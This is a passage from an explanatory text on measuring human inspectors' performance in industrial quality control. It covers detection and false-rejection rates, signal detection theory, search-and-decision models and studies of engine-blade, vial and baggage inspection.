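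The estimate of the detection rate becomes more precise only slowly as defective items are added. If the inspector finds 96 of 120 defective items, the interval is 72 to 86 percent, and for 240 of 300 it is 75 to 84 percent. Adding good items doesn't narrow the interval, because they affect only the estimate of the false rejection rate, so a set of 1,000 items with 30 defective ones measures detection no better than a set of 60 with 30 defective ones. If the plant wants a separate detection rate for cracks, the set must include enough cracked items to estimate it.

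A perfect score is also weak evidence unless the test includes many defective items. An inspector has to find 29 out of 29 defects to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they catch at least 90 percent. Showing that they catch at least 95 percent takes 59 out of 59, and at least 98 percent takes 149 out of 149. In the worked example, each inspector judged only 16 defective parts, three times each, for a total of 48 judgements. One miss in 48 is 2.1 percent, so an inspector could meet the 2 percent limit only by missing nothing, and even that wouldn't have shown that their true miss rate was 2 percent or less.

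It is tempting to enlarge the sample by pooling several inspectors' judgements. But judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. In *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), the statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out the effect on an estimate of the share of defective items. If each inspector judges g items, and ρ measures how alike one inspector's results are, the variance of the estimate is

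1 + (g − 1)ρ

times what it would be if a different inspector had judged every item. With 51 items per inspector and a ρ of only 0.04, the variance trebles. The 153 judgements of three inspectors are then worth 51 independent ones. Deming considered 0.04 an achievement in training that plants seldom reach.

A pooled detection rate has the same problem. It is better to measure the whole workforce by testing many inspectors on fewer items each, but finding out whether one particular inspector is good enough requires testing that person on many defects.

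### Fifty inspectors and 26 engine blades

In *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022), Aust and Pons showed photographs of 26 blades to 50 people from the industry, at three skill levels. Everyone saw each photograph twice, in random order, and decided each time whether the blade was fit for service, for a total of 2,600 verdicts.

On average, the participants gave the same verdict twice for 82.5 percent of the blades and the correct verdict twice for 67.7 percent. All 50 agreed with themselves and one another on only 4 of the 26 blades (15.4 percent), and they were right about all four.

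The 15.4 percent agreement depends heavily on the number of inspectors. Aust and Pons calculated 65 percent for two inspectors, 31 percent for five, and 23 percent for ten. Even if all 50 had been right 99 percent of the time, independently of each other, only about 37 percent of the blades would have received 100 identical verdicts. The study lists 80 percent as the minimum acceptable agreement between inspectors, which a group of 50 has almost no chance of reaching. Average agreement between pairs would be a fairer measure.

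The results for individuals are more informative, and they show how little consistency has to do with accuracy. Four people gave every blade the same verdict both times. One of them rejected 12 of the 18 good blades both times and judged only 54 percent of all the blades correctly. Another participant repeated the verdict on 25 of the 26 blades, yet passed seven of the eight defective ones both times. By repeatability alone, these two would be among the best inspectors in the study, but the first was far too strict and the second far too lenient. Signal detection theory measures this difference separately from ability.

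At the other extreme, one participant changed their verdict on 13 of the 26 blades, which is about what a coin would do.

Aust and Pons report that 20 of the 50 participants met the required standard when the two kinds of error were assessed separately. That figure is probably too high. In the individual results, exactly 20 people passed no defective blade both times they saw it and rejected less than a quarter of the good blades both times. If those are the 20 who qualified, a blade that someone passed once and rejected once didn't count as an error. The participant who matched the coin is among those 20, and could have passed all eight defective blades once. On a real line an inspector usually looks only once, so passing a defective blade that one time is a miss.

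The average miss rate has the same flaw. Participants passed 16 percent of the defective blades both times. The true miss rate per look is higher, and how much higher depends on how many of the mixed verdicts were on defective blades.

The study used only eight defective blades, too few to rank individuals precisely. For someone who caught six of them, the Wilson interval for their detection rate would be 41 to 93 percent. The averages over 50 people are more precise, but they describe judgements of photographs. Inspectors at a bench can also feel a blade's edge, and Aust's doctoral thesis, *Visual inspection of aircraft engine blades* (2022), reports that inspectors were more accurate when they could use touch as well as sight.

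### Three technicians, 16 vials and a machine

Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, compared inspection methods at a French hospital pharmacy using 16 vials of water whose condition was known. Ten vials contained glass particles, stopper fragments or textile fibres. Half of the 16 vials held 50 millilitres and the rest held 10.

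Three technicians judged each vial once by hand, against white and black backgrounds. They judged each one again by a semi-automated method, in which a machine spins the vial on rollers and a person looks at it through a magnifying lens for five seconds. An automated machine then inspected every vial 30 times, spinning it and comparing 40 successive images to find anything that moved.

The technicians made no mistakes, either by hand or with the rollers. The machine was right 78 percent of the time on the larger vials and 25 percent on the smaller ones. It found all the glass and stopper fragments in the larger vials but none in the smaller ones. It took 8 minutes to inspect 24 vials, while the technicians took 5 by hand and 3 with the rollers. The machine cost 88,000 euros, compared with 6,000 for the manual station and 20,000 for the semi-automated one.

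The study is inconsistent in two places, so its numbers need care when quoted. The abstract gives 28 percent as the machine's detection rate for visible particles, but in the results that is the rate for fibres alone. The formulas define a "false negative" as a good vial rated bad, but the table uses the term for a bad vial rated good.

The technicians' perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. For each method, three people judged the same ten defective vials, giving 30 verdicts. Treating those verdicts as independent gives a confidence interval of 89 to 100 percent for the share of defective vials caught, and the real uncertainty is greater because the verdicts share the same ten vials and three people. The technicians had also trained on the collection the test vials came from, so they had practised on these defects and may have recognised some of the vials. Nobody judged a vial twice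 by the same method, so the study can't show repeatability.

The evidence of the machine's failure is stronger, at least for that machine with those settings. Thirty inspections of one vial are little evidence about other vials, but the machine did not miss the same glass particle 30 times in a row by chance. People do not always do better than machines. In Aust's thesis, they did better than both of the inspection programs but detected fewer defects than a 3D scanner.

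### Why the line may do worse than the test

Inspectors who know they are being tested are probably more careful than usual, as in the earlier experiments. A plant can avoid this by slipping marked defective items into normal production without announcing when. It then has to make sure it recovers every one, so that none reach customers.

Test sets also contain a far higher share of defects than the production line does, which tends to overstate the share of defects that inspectors catch. In Aust and Pons's test, 31 percent of the blades were defective, and in the pharmacy's test, 63 percent of the vials were. When the pharmacy's technicians inspected a real batch of 300 vials, they rejected 4 or 5 percent.

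As in the vial example, a rejection is less likely to be correct on the production line than in a test. In the test by Down and colleagues, 45 of Inspector B's 47 rejections were correct, but they calculate that only about one in ten would be correct if 0.27 percent of parts were defective.

The known condition may be wrong. If the experts who set it miss the same defects as the inspectors, the study will report excellent results. An inspector who finds a defect the experts missed will be marked wrong. The experts can also apply a standard correctly when that standard has little to do with whether the product works. Keller (1989), in *Solder Joint Failure Detection*, investigated failed joints in missile systems and communications equipment after it had become clear that inspecting joints for brightness, smoothness and similar features was ineffective and inefficient. An inspector could score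 100 percent against such a standard and still pass joints that later fail.

Plants that can't establish the true condition of items sometimes measure agreement between inspectors instead. But inspectors often make the same mistakes, because they had the same training and the same defects are hard for everyone to see. In a made-up example from Trindade, two inspectors agree on 86 of 100 parts, with a kappa of 0.72. Compared with the known condition, one passes 19 percent of the bad parts and the other 13 percent. Both are wrong on seven of the parts they agree on, and comparing their verdicts with each other can't reveal those errors.

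## Separating an inspector's ability from strictness

An inspector's detection rate depends both on how well they can tell defective items from good ones and on how readily they reject an item when in doubt. In the engine-blade test, one participant consistently rejected most of the good blades and another consistently passed nearly all the defective ones. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of ability and strictness.

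Researchers at Michigan and Harvard developed signal detection theory for problems such as picking out radar signals from noise. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, a doctoral thesis by Embrey (1976), applied it to factory inspection. According to Embrey, earlier experimenters had assumed that a person either detects a faint signal or doesn't, so they couldn't explain why people reported signals that weren't there. Some experimenters told these people to be more careful, which made them less willing to report anything they weren't sure of.

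### Overlapping evidence

Embrey gives the example of someone checking coins by their appearance, weight and the sound they make when dropped. The theory assumes that the inspector combines these impressions into a single measure of how strongly they suggest that the coin is defective. Good coins differ slightly from one another, and the senses are noisy, so good coins produce a range of values. Defective coins produce higher values on average, but the two ranges overlap, so a good coin with an odd scratch can seem worse than a defective coin with a subtle flaw.

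Because the two groups overlap, no cut-off separates them perfectly. The inspector has to choose a level of evidence, called the criterion, and reject every coin that exceeds it. By lowering the criterion, the inspector catches more bad coins but also rejects more good ones, and raising it has the opposite effect.

In the simplest version of the theory, both groups follow bell-shaped normal curves of equal width. Discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The position of the criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the averages. Both come from the detection rate H (the "hit rate", written D in the formulas above) and the false rejection rate F:

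d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution, which Excel provides as NORM.S.INV. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

A d′ of 0 means the inspector can't tell good items from bad ones. According to BSI's *Guide to quality control and performance improvement using qualitative (attribute) data* (2003), a British standard, a d′ of 2 means the inspector has considerable difficulty, while a d′ of 4 means the task is fairly easy. When c is 0, the miss rate equals the false rejection rate. A negative c means the inspector leans toward rejecting items, and a positive c means the inspector leans toward accepting them.

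The word "strict" can cause confusion. In everyday speech, a strict inspector rejects many items, but in signal detection theory, an inspector with a strict criterion needs a lot of evidence to reject an item and so rejects very few. "Low criterion" and "high criterion" are safer terms.

BSI illustrates the theory with two doctors who have the same training and look for the same abnormality. Doctor A thinks early diagnosis may save a life and a false alarm leads only to a routine biopsy. Doctor B wants to avoid unnecessary surgery and expects the next check-up to catch anything missed. The table lists both doctors with some of the inspectors from earlier sections, and gives values of d′ and c calculated from the two rates.

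| | Detection | False rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A (BSI) | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Doctor B (BSI) | 72% | 8% | 1.99 | 0.41 |
| Inspector in the vial example | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Foil tab inspectors (See) | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Inspector A in the carmakers' worked example | 94% | 5% | 3.19 | 0.06 |
| Inspector C in the carmakers' worked example | 88% | 9% | 2.50 | 0.10 |

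Doctors A and B are equally good at telling the two conditions apart, and differ only in how much evidence they require. Their detection rates alone would make doctor A look much better.

### The Sandia result at a lower false rejection rate

See's inspectors rejected 85 percent of the defective parts and 35 percent of the good ones. Since z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.35) is −0.39, d′ is about 1.42 and c is about −0.33.

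These numbers make it possible to estimate what the same inspectors would have done if they could reject only 5 percent of good parts. Their ability stays the same, so

z(H) = d′ + z(0.05) = 1.42 − 1.64 = −0.22,

which gives a detection rate of about 41 percent. In the batch with 200 defective vials, an inspector with this d′ would catch 82, compared with 160 for the inspector in the example. Conversely, if the vial inspector were willing to reject 35 percent of good vials, their detection rate would rise from 80 to 98 percent.

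So a detection rate means little without the matching false rejection rate. The people in See's experiment had a detection rate of 85 percent, but they discriminated much less well than the vial inspector, whose rate was 80 percent. Their lower d′ doesn't show that they were poor inspectors, because d′ depends on the task as well as the person, and flaws in foil may be hard to tell from harmless creases.

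The criterion score also depends on how a study defines it, so the definition is worth checking. Embrey measures it from the average of the good items instead of the midpoint. On that scale, See's inspectors score 0.39 instead of −0.33, which could make them look reluctant to reject.

### Getting both rates from normal production

A plant can calculate d′ and c from a known-condition test set, but it can also estimate them from its ordinary output if someone re-examines samples of both the accepted and the rejected items. Drury and Addison (1973), in *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density*, analysed ten months of such records from inspectors of glass products. If A is the share of all items that the inspectors accept, x is the share of rejected items that are really good and y is the share of accepted items that are really defective, then

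H = (1 − x)(1 − A) / [(1 − x)(1 − A) + yA]

F = x(1 − A) / [x(1 − A) + (1 − y)A].

In the vial example, A is 0.935, x is 0.754 and y is 0.0043, which reproduces the 80 and 5 percent. y is the hardest to estimate well, because only 0.43 percent of accepted vials are defective and measuring so small a share takes a sample of thousands. The re-examiners also make mistakes, and Embrey suspects that those at the glassworks were under the same pressures as the inspectors, such as customers whose requirements kept changing.

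### Where the criterion should be

The best criterion depends on how common defects are and how much each kind of error costs. Consider a doubtful item. Rejecting it is worthwhile if the expected cost of passing it, should it be defective, is greater than the expected cost of rejecting it, should it be good. With p for the defect rate, the inspector should reject when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a defective item as from a good one, where

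β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss].

Embrey's fuller formula also counts the value of correct verdicts, adding the value of a correct acceptance to the cost of a false rejection, and the value of a detection to the cost of a miss. When the two bell curves have equal width, the best position for the criterion is c = ln(β) / d′.

Suppose a missed defective vial costs 50 times as much as a wasted good one. With 2 percent of vials defective, β is 49 / 50, or 0.98, and the best c is almost 0. The inspector in the example has a c of 0.40, which is too high. Lowering it to 0 would raise the detection rate to 89 percent and the false rejection rate to 11 percent. Misses would fall from 40 to about 21, and wasted good vials would rise from 490 to about 1,048. If a wasted vial counts as one unit of cost, the total cost would fall from 2,490 to about 2,100, or about 15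 percent, with no improvement in the inspector's ability.

The calculation can also start from an inspector's actual criterion and find the cost ratio that would make it the best one. The vial inspector's criterion would be best if a miss cost about 18 times as much as a false rejection. The criterion See's inspectors used would be best, for a product with 2 percent defective items, if a miss cost about 78 times as much. That ratio isn't excessive for a safety-critical part of a nuclear weapon. These inspectors' high scrap rate comes mainly from their low d′, so a plant that demanded fewer rejects from them would get more misses.

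The formula also implies that a good inspector should behave differently when the defect rate changes. The usual models assume that an inspector performs the same whatever the quality of the incoming product, so *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* builds signal detection theory into its sampling plans.

### Whether inspectors reach the best criterion

Inspectors tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998), Chi and Drury had ten people check numbers printed on computer-generated images of chips and decide whether to accept each chip. The researchers varied the defect rate and the payoffs. Of five models of how people might optimise, the one that fit best assumed that people maximise their expected payoff, with an adjustment for "sluggish beta", the tendency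 to shift the criterion less than is optimal.

In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), Chi and Drury made the task harder by having ten people search for possible defects as well as judge them. The participants still adjusted their criteria to the defect rate and the costs to some extent, but they often stopped weighing the evidence and followed a simpler rule, such as rejecting everything suspicious they found or accepting all of it. Both experiments were small, but real inspection usually involves searching too, so the second result is probably the better guide to inspection in a factory.

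An older study with working inspectors was even less encouraging. Wallack and Adams (1969) had seven inspectors look for nicked or scraped conductors in samples of 260 electrical cables, of which 5, 15, 25 or 35 percent were defective. Inspectors gained one point for each correct verdict and lost three for each error of either kind, so the best β depended only on the defect rate, falling from 19 at 5 percent defective to about 1.9 at 35 percent. The inspectors' average β didn't consistently fall as the defect rate rose, and it was furthest from the best value at 5 percent defective.

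Embrey, who reviewed the experiment, doubts that such comparisons with the optimum mean much. Wallack and Adams never checked that their data fitted the theory, and when Embrey plotted the results, only two of the seven inspectors showed roughly the expected pattern. The inspectors had also practised with only some of the defect rates, and the points had no real value to them. Embrey still concludes that the inspectors didn't seem to adjust their criteria to the defect rate.

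People adjust their criterion better when they can tell what the defect rate is. In Embrey's laboratory experiments, participants adjusted it when the rate changed between sessions, provided they got feedback. When the rate changed within a session, they needed a warning beforehand. At the glassworks, the inspectors' criterion followed the quality of the incoming glass as the theory predicts only after they got their results back faster.

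The glass inspectors may not have been minimising total cost, though. Drury and Addison concluded that they were trying to keep the percentage of defective items leaving the plant constant, which was one of the things their managers judged them on. Inspectors set their criterion by the consequences that matter to them. Embrey points out that an inspector who knows that too many rejects could get a colleague dismissed may start passing borderline work. BSI warns that how much an inspector rejects can depend more on the usual reject rate for the job or department than on the actual quality. An inspector with a badly placed criterion may therefore understand the situation well but be responding to the wrong incentives.

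### Matching the remedy to the fault

A low d′ means good and defective items look too much alike to the inspector. Telling the inspector to be more careful will mostly move the criterion, so they will miss fewer defects but reject more good items. The plant needs to make defects easier to see or recognise, for example with better lighting, magnification, reference samples or training in what the defects look like.

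If an inspector's ability (d′) is adequate but they are too strict or too lenient (c), they need a clearer standard for what to reject, different incentives or feedback on past verdicts, not better lighting. The feedback should cover both missed faults and wrongly rejected good items. BSI cautions that inspectors who hear only about their misses may start rejecting more good items, and that paying them by the number of faults found can have the same effect.

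In the carmakers' worked example, Inspector C missed twice as many defective parts as Inspector A. C's criterion is close to A's, but C's d′ is lower, meaning C is less able to tell defective parts from good ones. To match A's detection rate by rejecting more readily, C would have to reject about 17 percent of the good parts instead of 9. Practice with borderline parts or a better gauge would help C more than being told to reject more.

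The criterion can also be the only problem. According to Embrey, Lusted (1971) found that radiologists who disagreed about X-rays differed in their criteria, not in their ability to see abnormalities. Training them to see abnormalities better would have done little to make their diagnoses agree.

*The analysis of industrial inspection* (Sheehan and Drury, 1971), which Embrey reviews, describes inspectors of steel hooks who rarely rejected good hooks but missed many defective ones. Misses were the expensive error in that factory, so the inspectors' criterion was too high. One woman's results differed from the others' because she was rejecting large numbers of good hooks for a surface blemish that she should have ignored. These false rejections would lower her calculated d′, even though her eyesight was fine. She was using a different definition of a defect, which a short conversation could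 correct. Before spending money to raise an inspector's low d′, it makes sense to look through the rejected items and find out why the inspector rejected them.

The effects of the remedies also overlap somewhat. Feedback should mainly affect the criterion, but at the glassworks faster feedback also raised d′, and the percentage of faults missed fell by half. Embrey finds the reason unclear, but suggests that the people who re-examined the glass may have provided training as well as feedback, by teaching the inspectors what the critical defects looked like.

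### Pooled results

The formulas describe one person judging one kind of defect. Most published figures combine several of each, which can distort d′.

Pooling the verdicts of inspectors with different criteria usually makes them look less able than they are. If BSI's two doctors saw equal numbers of patients, their combined detection rate would be 82.5 percent and their combined false alarm rate 19.5 percent. Those rates give a d′ of 1.79, although each doctor's own d′ is nearly 2. The Sandia figure of 1.42 comes from the pooled verdicts of 82 people, so the typical inspector's d′ may have been somewhat higher.

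Pooling different types of defect makes d′ depend on the mix, just as the detection rate does. For the vial inspector who catches 95 percent of cracks and 65 percent of particles, d′ is 3.29 for cracks and 2.03 for particles. The pooled d′ is 2.49 for a batch with equal numbers of each, but 2.24 for a batch with three particles for every crack. Accuracy varied widely between types of defect in See's experiment, so a single d′ doesn't show large differences in how well inspectors detected each type.

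### Unequal spread

Defective items often vary more than good ones, because an item can be defective in many ways. The bell curve for defective items is then wider, and the simple formula for d′ gives different answers for the same ability at different criteria. Embrey repeats an example from Theodor (1972) of a person tested under three conditions:

| Detection | False rejection | d′ if the curves are equally wide | Distance between averages if the defective curve is twice as wide |
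|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 84% | 69% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the distance in standard deviations of the good items. The person's ability falls by two-thirds if the two curves are equally wide, but doesn't change if the defective curve is twice as wide as the good one.

The same uncertainty affects the estimate that See's inspectors would detect 41 percent of defects at a 5 percent false rejection rate. The estimate would be 51 percent if evidence from defective tabs varied 1.25 times as much as evidence from good ones, and 66 percent if it varied twice as much. The 41 percent figure is therefore imprecise, but all three estimates are well below 85 percent, so the main point still holds.

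To check the assumption, a plant needs several pairs of H and F from the same inspector at different criteria. The easiest way to get them is to ask the inspector how sure he or she is of each decision. In one experiment that Embrey describes, inspectors sorted items into four boxes, from "definitely accept" to "definitely reject". Each boundary between boxes is a separate criterion with its own H and F. If a plot of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line with a slope of 1, the plant can use the simple formulas. A slope below 1 means that the defective items vary more than the good ones.

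d′ is also hard to estimate from small samples. For the inspector who caught 24 of 30 defective items, the confidence interval of 63 to 90 percent means d′ could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.9, even if the false rejection rate were known to be exactly 5 percent. If the inspector finds every defect, z(H) is infinite and d′ has no value. A common fix is to add half a detection to the count and one item to the total. But then 10 out of 10 gives a z(H) of 1.69 and 100 out of 100 gives 2.58, so the score of an inspector who misses nothing depends on how many defective items the test includes. Embrey found that Wallack and Adams had used an adjustment for such cases without saying so, and that it had inflated their averages.

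### Defects the inspector never looks at

The theory's most serious problem for inspection is that it treats every miss as a judgement. An inspector can also miss a crack because their eyes never land on it. Changing the criterion won't prevent such a miss, because the inspector has no evidence to judge.

Suppose the vial inspector never looks at 15 percent of the defects and treats those vials as if they were good. To detect 80 percent of defects overall, the inspector must reject 93 percent of the vials whose defects they look at. Their d′ for those vials is about 3.1, compared with 2.5 overall, so they are much better at judging defects than the overall figures suggest. If they now lower their criterion until they reject 35 percent of good vials, the simple theory predicts that they will detect 98 percent of defects and miss 4 in 200. They would actually detect about 90 percent and miss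 20, and some of those detections would be luck, because the inspector would have rejected a defective vial for a harmless mark.

For this reason, Drury combined signal detection theory with a theory of visual search in 1975. In the combined model, the inspector has to find a possible defect before judging it. See and colleagues report that the model fits well. Across 11 data sets, the correlation between its predictions and the observed detections and false rejections was above 0.8 in all but one case.

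## Finding out whether defects are missed in search or in judgement

As a formula, Drury's combined model of search and judgement is

detection rate = P(found) × P(rejected if found).

If one inspector finds 80 percent of the defects and judges them all correctly, and another finds every defect but wrongly accepts a fifth of them, both have a detection rate of 80 percent. The rate alone therefore can't show whether an inspector misses defects in search or in judgement. More time to look might help the first inspector, but the second needs a clearer standard.

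### How the eye searches

People see fine detail only close to the point they are looking at. To search an object, they hold their eyes still for a fraction of a second, then jump to another point. Each pause is called a fixation, and the area around it from which the eye takes in information is called the visual lobe. The Federal Aviation Administration defines the edge of the lobe as the point where the chance of detecting the target falls to 50 percent. The lobe is therefore larger for a big, high-contrast defect than for a faint one.

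Suppose the surface of a casting is 30 lobes in area and an inspector makes three fixations a second. If the search is perfectly systematic, with no gaps and no repeats, the inspector covers the casting in 10 seconds and finds a defect after 5 seconds on average. If the search is completely random, the inspector may return to places already checked, so each fixation has a 1 in 30 chance of landing on the defect and finding it takes 10 seconds on average.

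Real searches fall somewhere in between. Schorn says that unless inspectors have had training or other guidance, their eyes follow a path more like random wandering than the straight back-and-forth lines, as in reading, that many people imagine.

For a random search, the chance of missing the defect on every one of n fixations is (29/30)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−n/30). Expressed in time, this gives the random-search law:

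P(found by time t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ),

where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the mean time to find a defect that is there. Here τ is 10 seconds, so the inspector finds 63 percent of defects within 10 seconds and 86 percent within 20.

Small changes in visibility can have a large effect on τ. If a fainter defect is visible only half as far from the point of fixation, the lobe has a quarter of the area and τ rises to 40 seconds. In 20 seconds, the inspector would find 39 percent of these defects.

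### What more time buys

Suppose the inspector has 20 seconds per casting and rejects 92 percent of the defects found. The detection rate is 0.865 × 0.92, or about 80 percent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 castings with one defect each when the time is shorter or longer.

| Time per casting | Detection rate | Defects never found | Defects found but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 58% | 368 | 51 |
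| 20 seconds | 80% | 135 | 69 |
| 40 seconds | 90% | 18 | 79 |

Two-thirds of the misses at 20 seconds are failures of search, but by 40 seconds four-fifths are failures of judgement. No amount of extra time will raise the detection rate above 92 percent. Increasing the time from 10 to 20 seconds catches 214 more defects, while increasing it from 20 to 40 catches only 108 more.

More time also leads to more false rejections. See and colleagues report that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. The two-stage model can explain this, because an inspector must find a harmless mark before rejecting a good casting for it. Suppose every good casting has one faint mark with a τ of 40 seconds, and the inspector wrongly rejects 10 percent of the marks found. The false rejection rate is then 3.9 percent at 20 seconds and 6.3 percent at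 40. In a batch of 10,000 castings, 2 percent of them defective, doubling the time from 20 to 40 seconds would catch about 22 more defective castings and reject about 234 more good ones.

Given 40 seconds instead of 20, this inspector finds more of the marks but judges each one exactly as before. Signal detection theory's formulas give a criterion score, c, of 0.47 at 20 seconds and 0.11 at 40. That drop can be mistaken for a change in strictness, because a lower c normally means that an inspector is more willing to reject.

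The reverse may have happened in *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), in which certified airport screeners inspected X-ray images for four hours, or 1,000 images. By the last hour they detected fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms, which the researchers interpret as a shift in criterion. But the screeners were also stopping their searches sooner, and a shorter search would lower both rates even if the criterion stayed the same.

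The search law can also help a plant decide how long inspectors should look. Let p be the defect rate, J the share of found defects that the inspector rejects, M the cost of a miss and k the cost of one second of inspection. Leaving false rejections aside, another second is worth its cost until

t = τ × ln[pJM / (kτ)].

If 2 percent of castings are defective, a miss costs $100 and each second of inspection costs one cent, the best inspection time is about 29 seconds per casting. If 0.2 percent are defective, the best time falls to about 6 seconds, and the inspector would catch only 42 percent of the defects. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* develops models of this kind for systematic search, following earlier models for random search. It points out that ordinary work measurement is a poor way to choose a standard speed, and that the data for a search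 model are easy to collect.

### Tests of the model

Drury tested the model on flat glass in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975). One experiment measured search by having inspectors look for known defects in sheets of glass. Another measured judgement by having them look directly at a small dot and decide whether it was above or below the required standard. Drury then used both results to predict how inspectors would perform in the factory. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to factory results, because the model's parameters came from the experiments.

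Spitz and Drury tested the model's predictions in 1978, again on sheet materials. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, they proposed that search and decision are separate stages whose contributions add together, and their experiments supported this. If so, a stricter standard might make inspectors spend longer judging each doubtful mark but shouldn't slow their search.

Drury applied the model to sampling plans in *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978). Many studies had found that inspectors' error rates changed with the quality of the incoming items, the complexity of the items and the type of fault. A model of search and decision can explain some of these changes.

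The largest tests involved airport baggage. Drury, Ghylin and Schwaninger (2007), in *Large-scale validation of a security inspection model*, analysed four existing data sets, covering 564 experienced screeners and 58 novices on two continents, and ran a new experiment with 22 screeners and 24 other people. The model held in all but one comparison. The correlations that See and colleagues quote come from this work.

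For baggage, the researchers used a fuller version of the search law:

P(detected by time t) = P_d × [1 − e^(−(t − N)/S)].

S is the mean search time, and N is the non-search time, which covers recognising the object, deciding about it and pressing a key. P_d is the share of threats that the screener eventually detects. The same equation, with different values, describes false alarms. In *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, Koller, Drury and Schwaninger fitted the equation to the response times of 193 screeners. On average, it explained 96 percent of the variation for detections and 90 percent for false alarms.

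These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a cumulative curve can only rise and many smooth curves would fit it closely. The baggage results show that the model describes well how detections build up over time. Drury's glass study is better evidence that search and judgement are separate abilities that a plant can measure one at a time.

### Diagnosing a real line

A plant can find out whether its inspectors miss defects in search or in judgement by using a known-condition test set, provided someone has recorded the position of every defect. The inspectors examine the items in the usual way and point out any defects they find. Later, someone shows them the items again, points to one mark on each, and asks only whether it is bad enough to reject. Some of the marks have to be harmless, or the inspectors will soon learn to reject whatever they are shown.

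Suppose the set has 120 defective castings and an inspector misses 24 of them in free search. When the organiser points out those 24 defects, the inspector rejects 16 of the castings and accepts 8. About two-thirds of the misses were probably failures of search, and the other third failures of judgement. With only 24 misses, though, the Wilson interval for the search share runs from 47 to 82 percent, so search clearly matters but may account for less than half of the misses.

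The test probably makes inspectors' judgement look better than it is on the line, because pointing at a mark suggests that something may be wrong with it. Chi and Drury's participants fell back on simple rules when they had to search as well as judge, and the test wouldn't show inspectors doing the same, because someone else has done the searching.

As a simple cross-check, the plant can give the same inspectors twice as long. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger distinguish errors that more time would fix, which they link to search, from errors that remain because the inspector makes the wrong decision with the information available. If doubling the time barely reduces the misses, the plant should look at judgement first.

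Response times provide another clue, and a computer-based test records them automatically. Rearranging the baggage equation gives

ln[1 − P(t) / P_d] = −(t − N) / S,

which is a straight line when plotted against time. Suppose an inspector makes half of all their detections within 9 seconds and 90 percent within 25 seconds. The logarithms are −0.69 and −2.30, so the line falls by 1.61 over 16 seconds. That makes S about 10 seconds and N about 2.

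Koller and colleagues used this method to compare 98 screeners who had practised with a training program for six months and 95 who hadn't. The trained screeners had shorter non-search times for every type of threat, but their search times were shorter only for homemade bombs and a mixed category of other threats, not for guns or knives. Training had mainly made them quicker at recognising and judging what they found.

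The method measures how long each stage takes, not how many threats each stage misses. P_d is the screener's overall detection rate, so threats they never found and threats they judged harmless both lower it. The pictures also disappeared after 10 seconds, which cut some searches short. To count misses by cause, a plant still has to point the defects out to inspectors or track where they look.

Search usually seems to be the weaker stage. The Federal Aviation Administration's researchers analysed video of the twelve airline inspectors working on the cracked test panels, and concluded that search affected most inspectors' performance more than decision did. See and colleagues also describe search as the part of inspection least likely to succeed. Schorn suggests that when a customer returns a defective item, an inspector who says they never saw the defect may be telling the truth.

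People outperformed an early machine at judgement, however. In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task*, inspectors and a prototype device examined the same 162 metal cylinders for four types of fault. The inspectors did significantly better, largely because they made more sophisticated decisions. The study dates from the early 1980s, so it is weak evidence about current machines, but a plant could run the same comparison to learn whether to automate search or judgement.

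### Where engine-blade inspectors looked

Eye tracking comes closest to observing a search failure directly. Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021) used it in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* to study 50 people from an engine repair shop, including 18 inspectors. The researchers photographed 12 blades, eight of them defective, before and after cleaning. Participants circled any defects they saw, with no time limit, while cameras recorded their eye movements.

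The researchers sort misses into three groups:

- In a search error, the participant never looks at the defect.
- In a recognition error, the participant's eyes land on the defect but move on without the person noticing anything worth considering.
- In a decision error, the participant examines the defect and wrongly accepts it.

Whether an error counts as a recognition error or a decision error depends on how long the person looked at the mark. Other researchers have set the boundary at anywhere from 0.6 to 1 second. A long look can also mean that the person is struggling to interpret the mark, so Aust and colleagues used the participants' circles as further evidence.

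Recognition errors don't fit the two-stage model well. If an inspector looks at a crack without noticing it, the miss would usually count as a search failure in the test where someone points out the defects. But teaching the inspector to cover the whole surface wouldn't prevent it, because the inspector already looked in the right place. Better contrast or practice in recognising cracks would be more useful.

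Aust and colleagues compared how an inspector, an engineer and an assembly operator inspected one blade with two defects. All three missed both defects when the blade was dirty and found both when it was clean. On the dirty blade, the inspector never looked at the defect on the leading edge, and looked at the one on the trailing edge for some time but accepted it. The engineer and the assembly operator looked at both defects but recognised neither. The inspector was the fastest, and the assembly operator took more than four times as long but still missed both defects.

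These three cases show that people can miss the same defect for different reasons. All three people looked at the same blade and were chosen because their results matched, so we can't tell from them how often experts or novices make each type of error.

The results for all 50 participants are more reliable. The participants gave the correct verdict on 87 percent of the clean blades and 67 percent of the dirty ones. Inspectors were no more accurate than the others but worked about one and a half times as fast. Inspectors and engineers were more likely to concentrate on the edges of the blade, where the most critical damage occurs, while assembly operators looked over the whole surface. Concentrating on the edges saves time but could make inspectors more likely to miss a dent in the middle.

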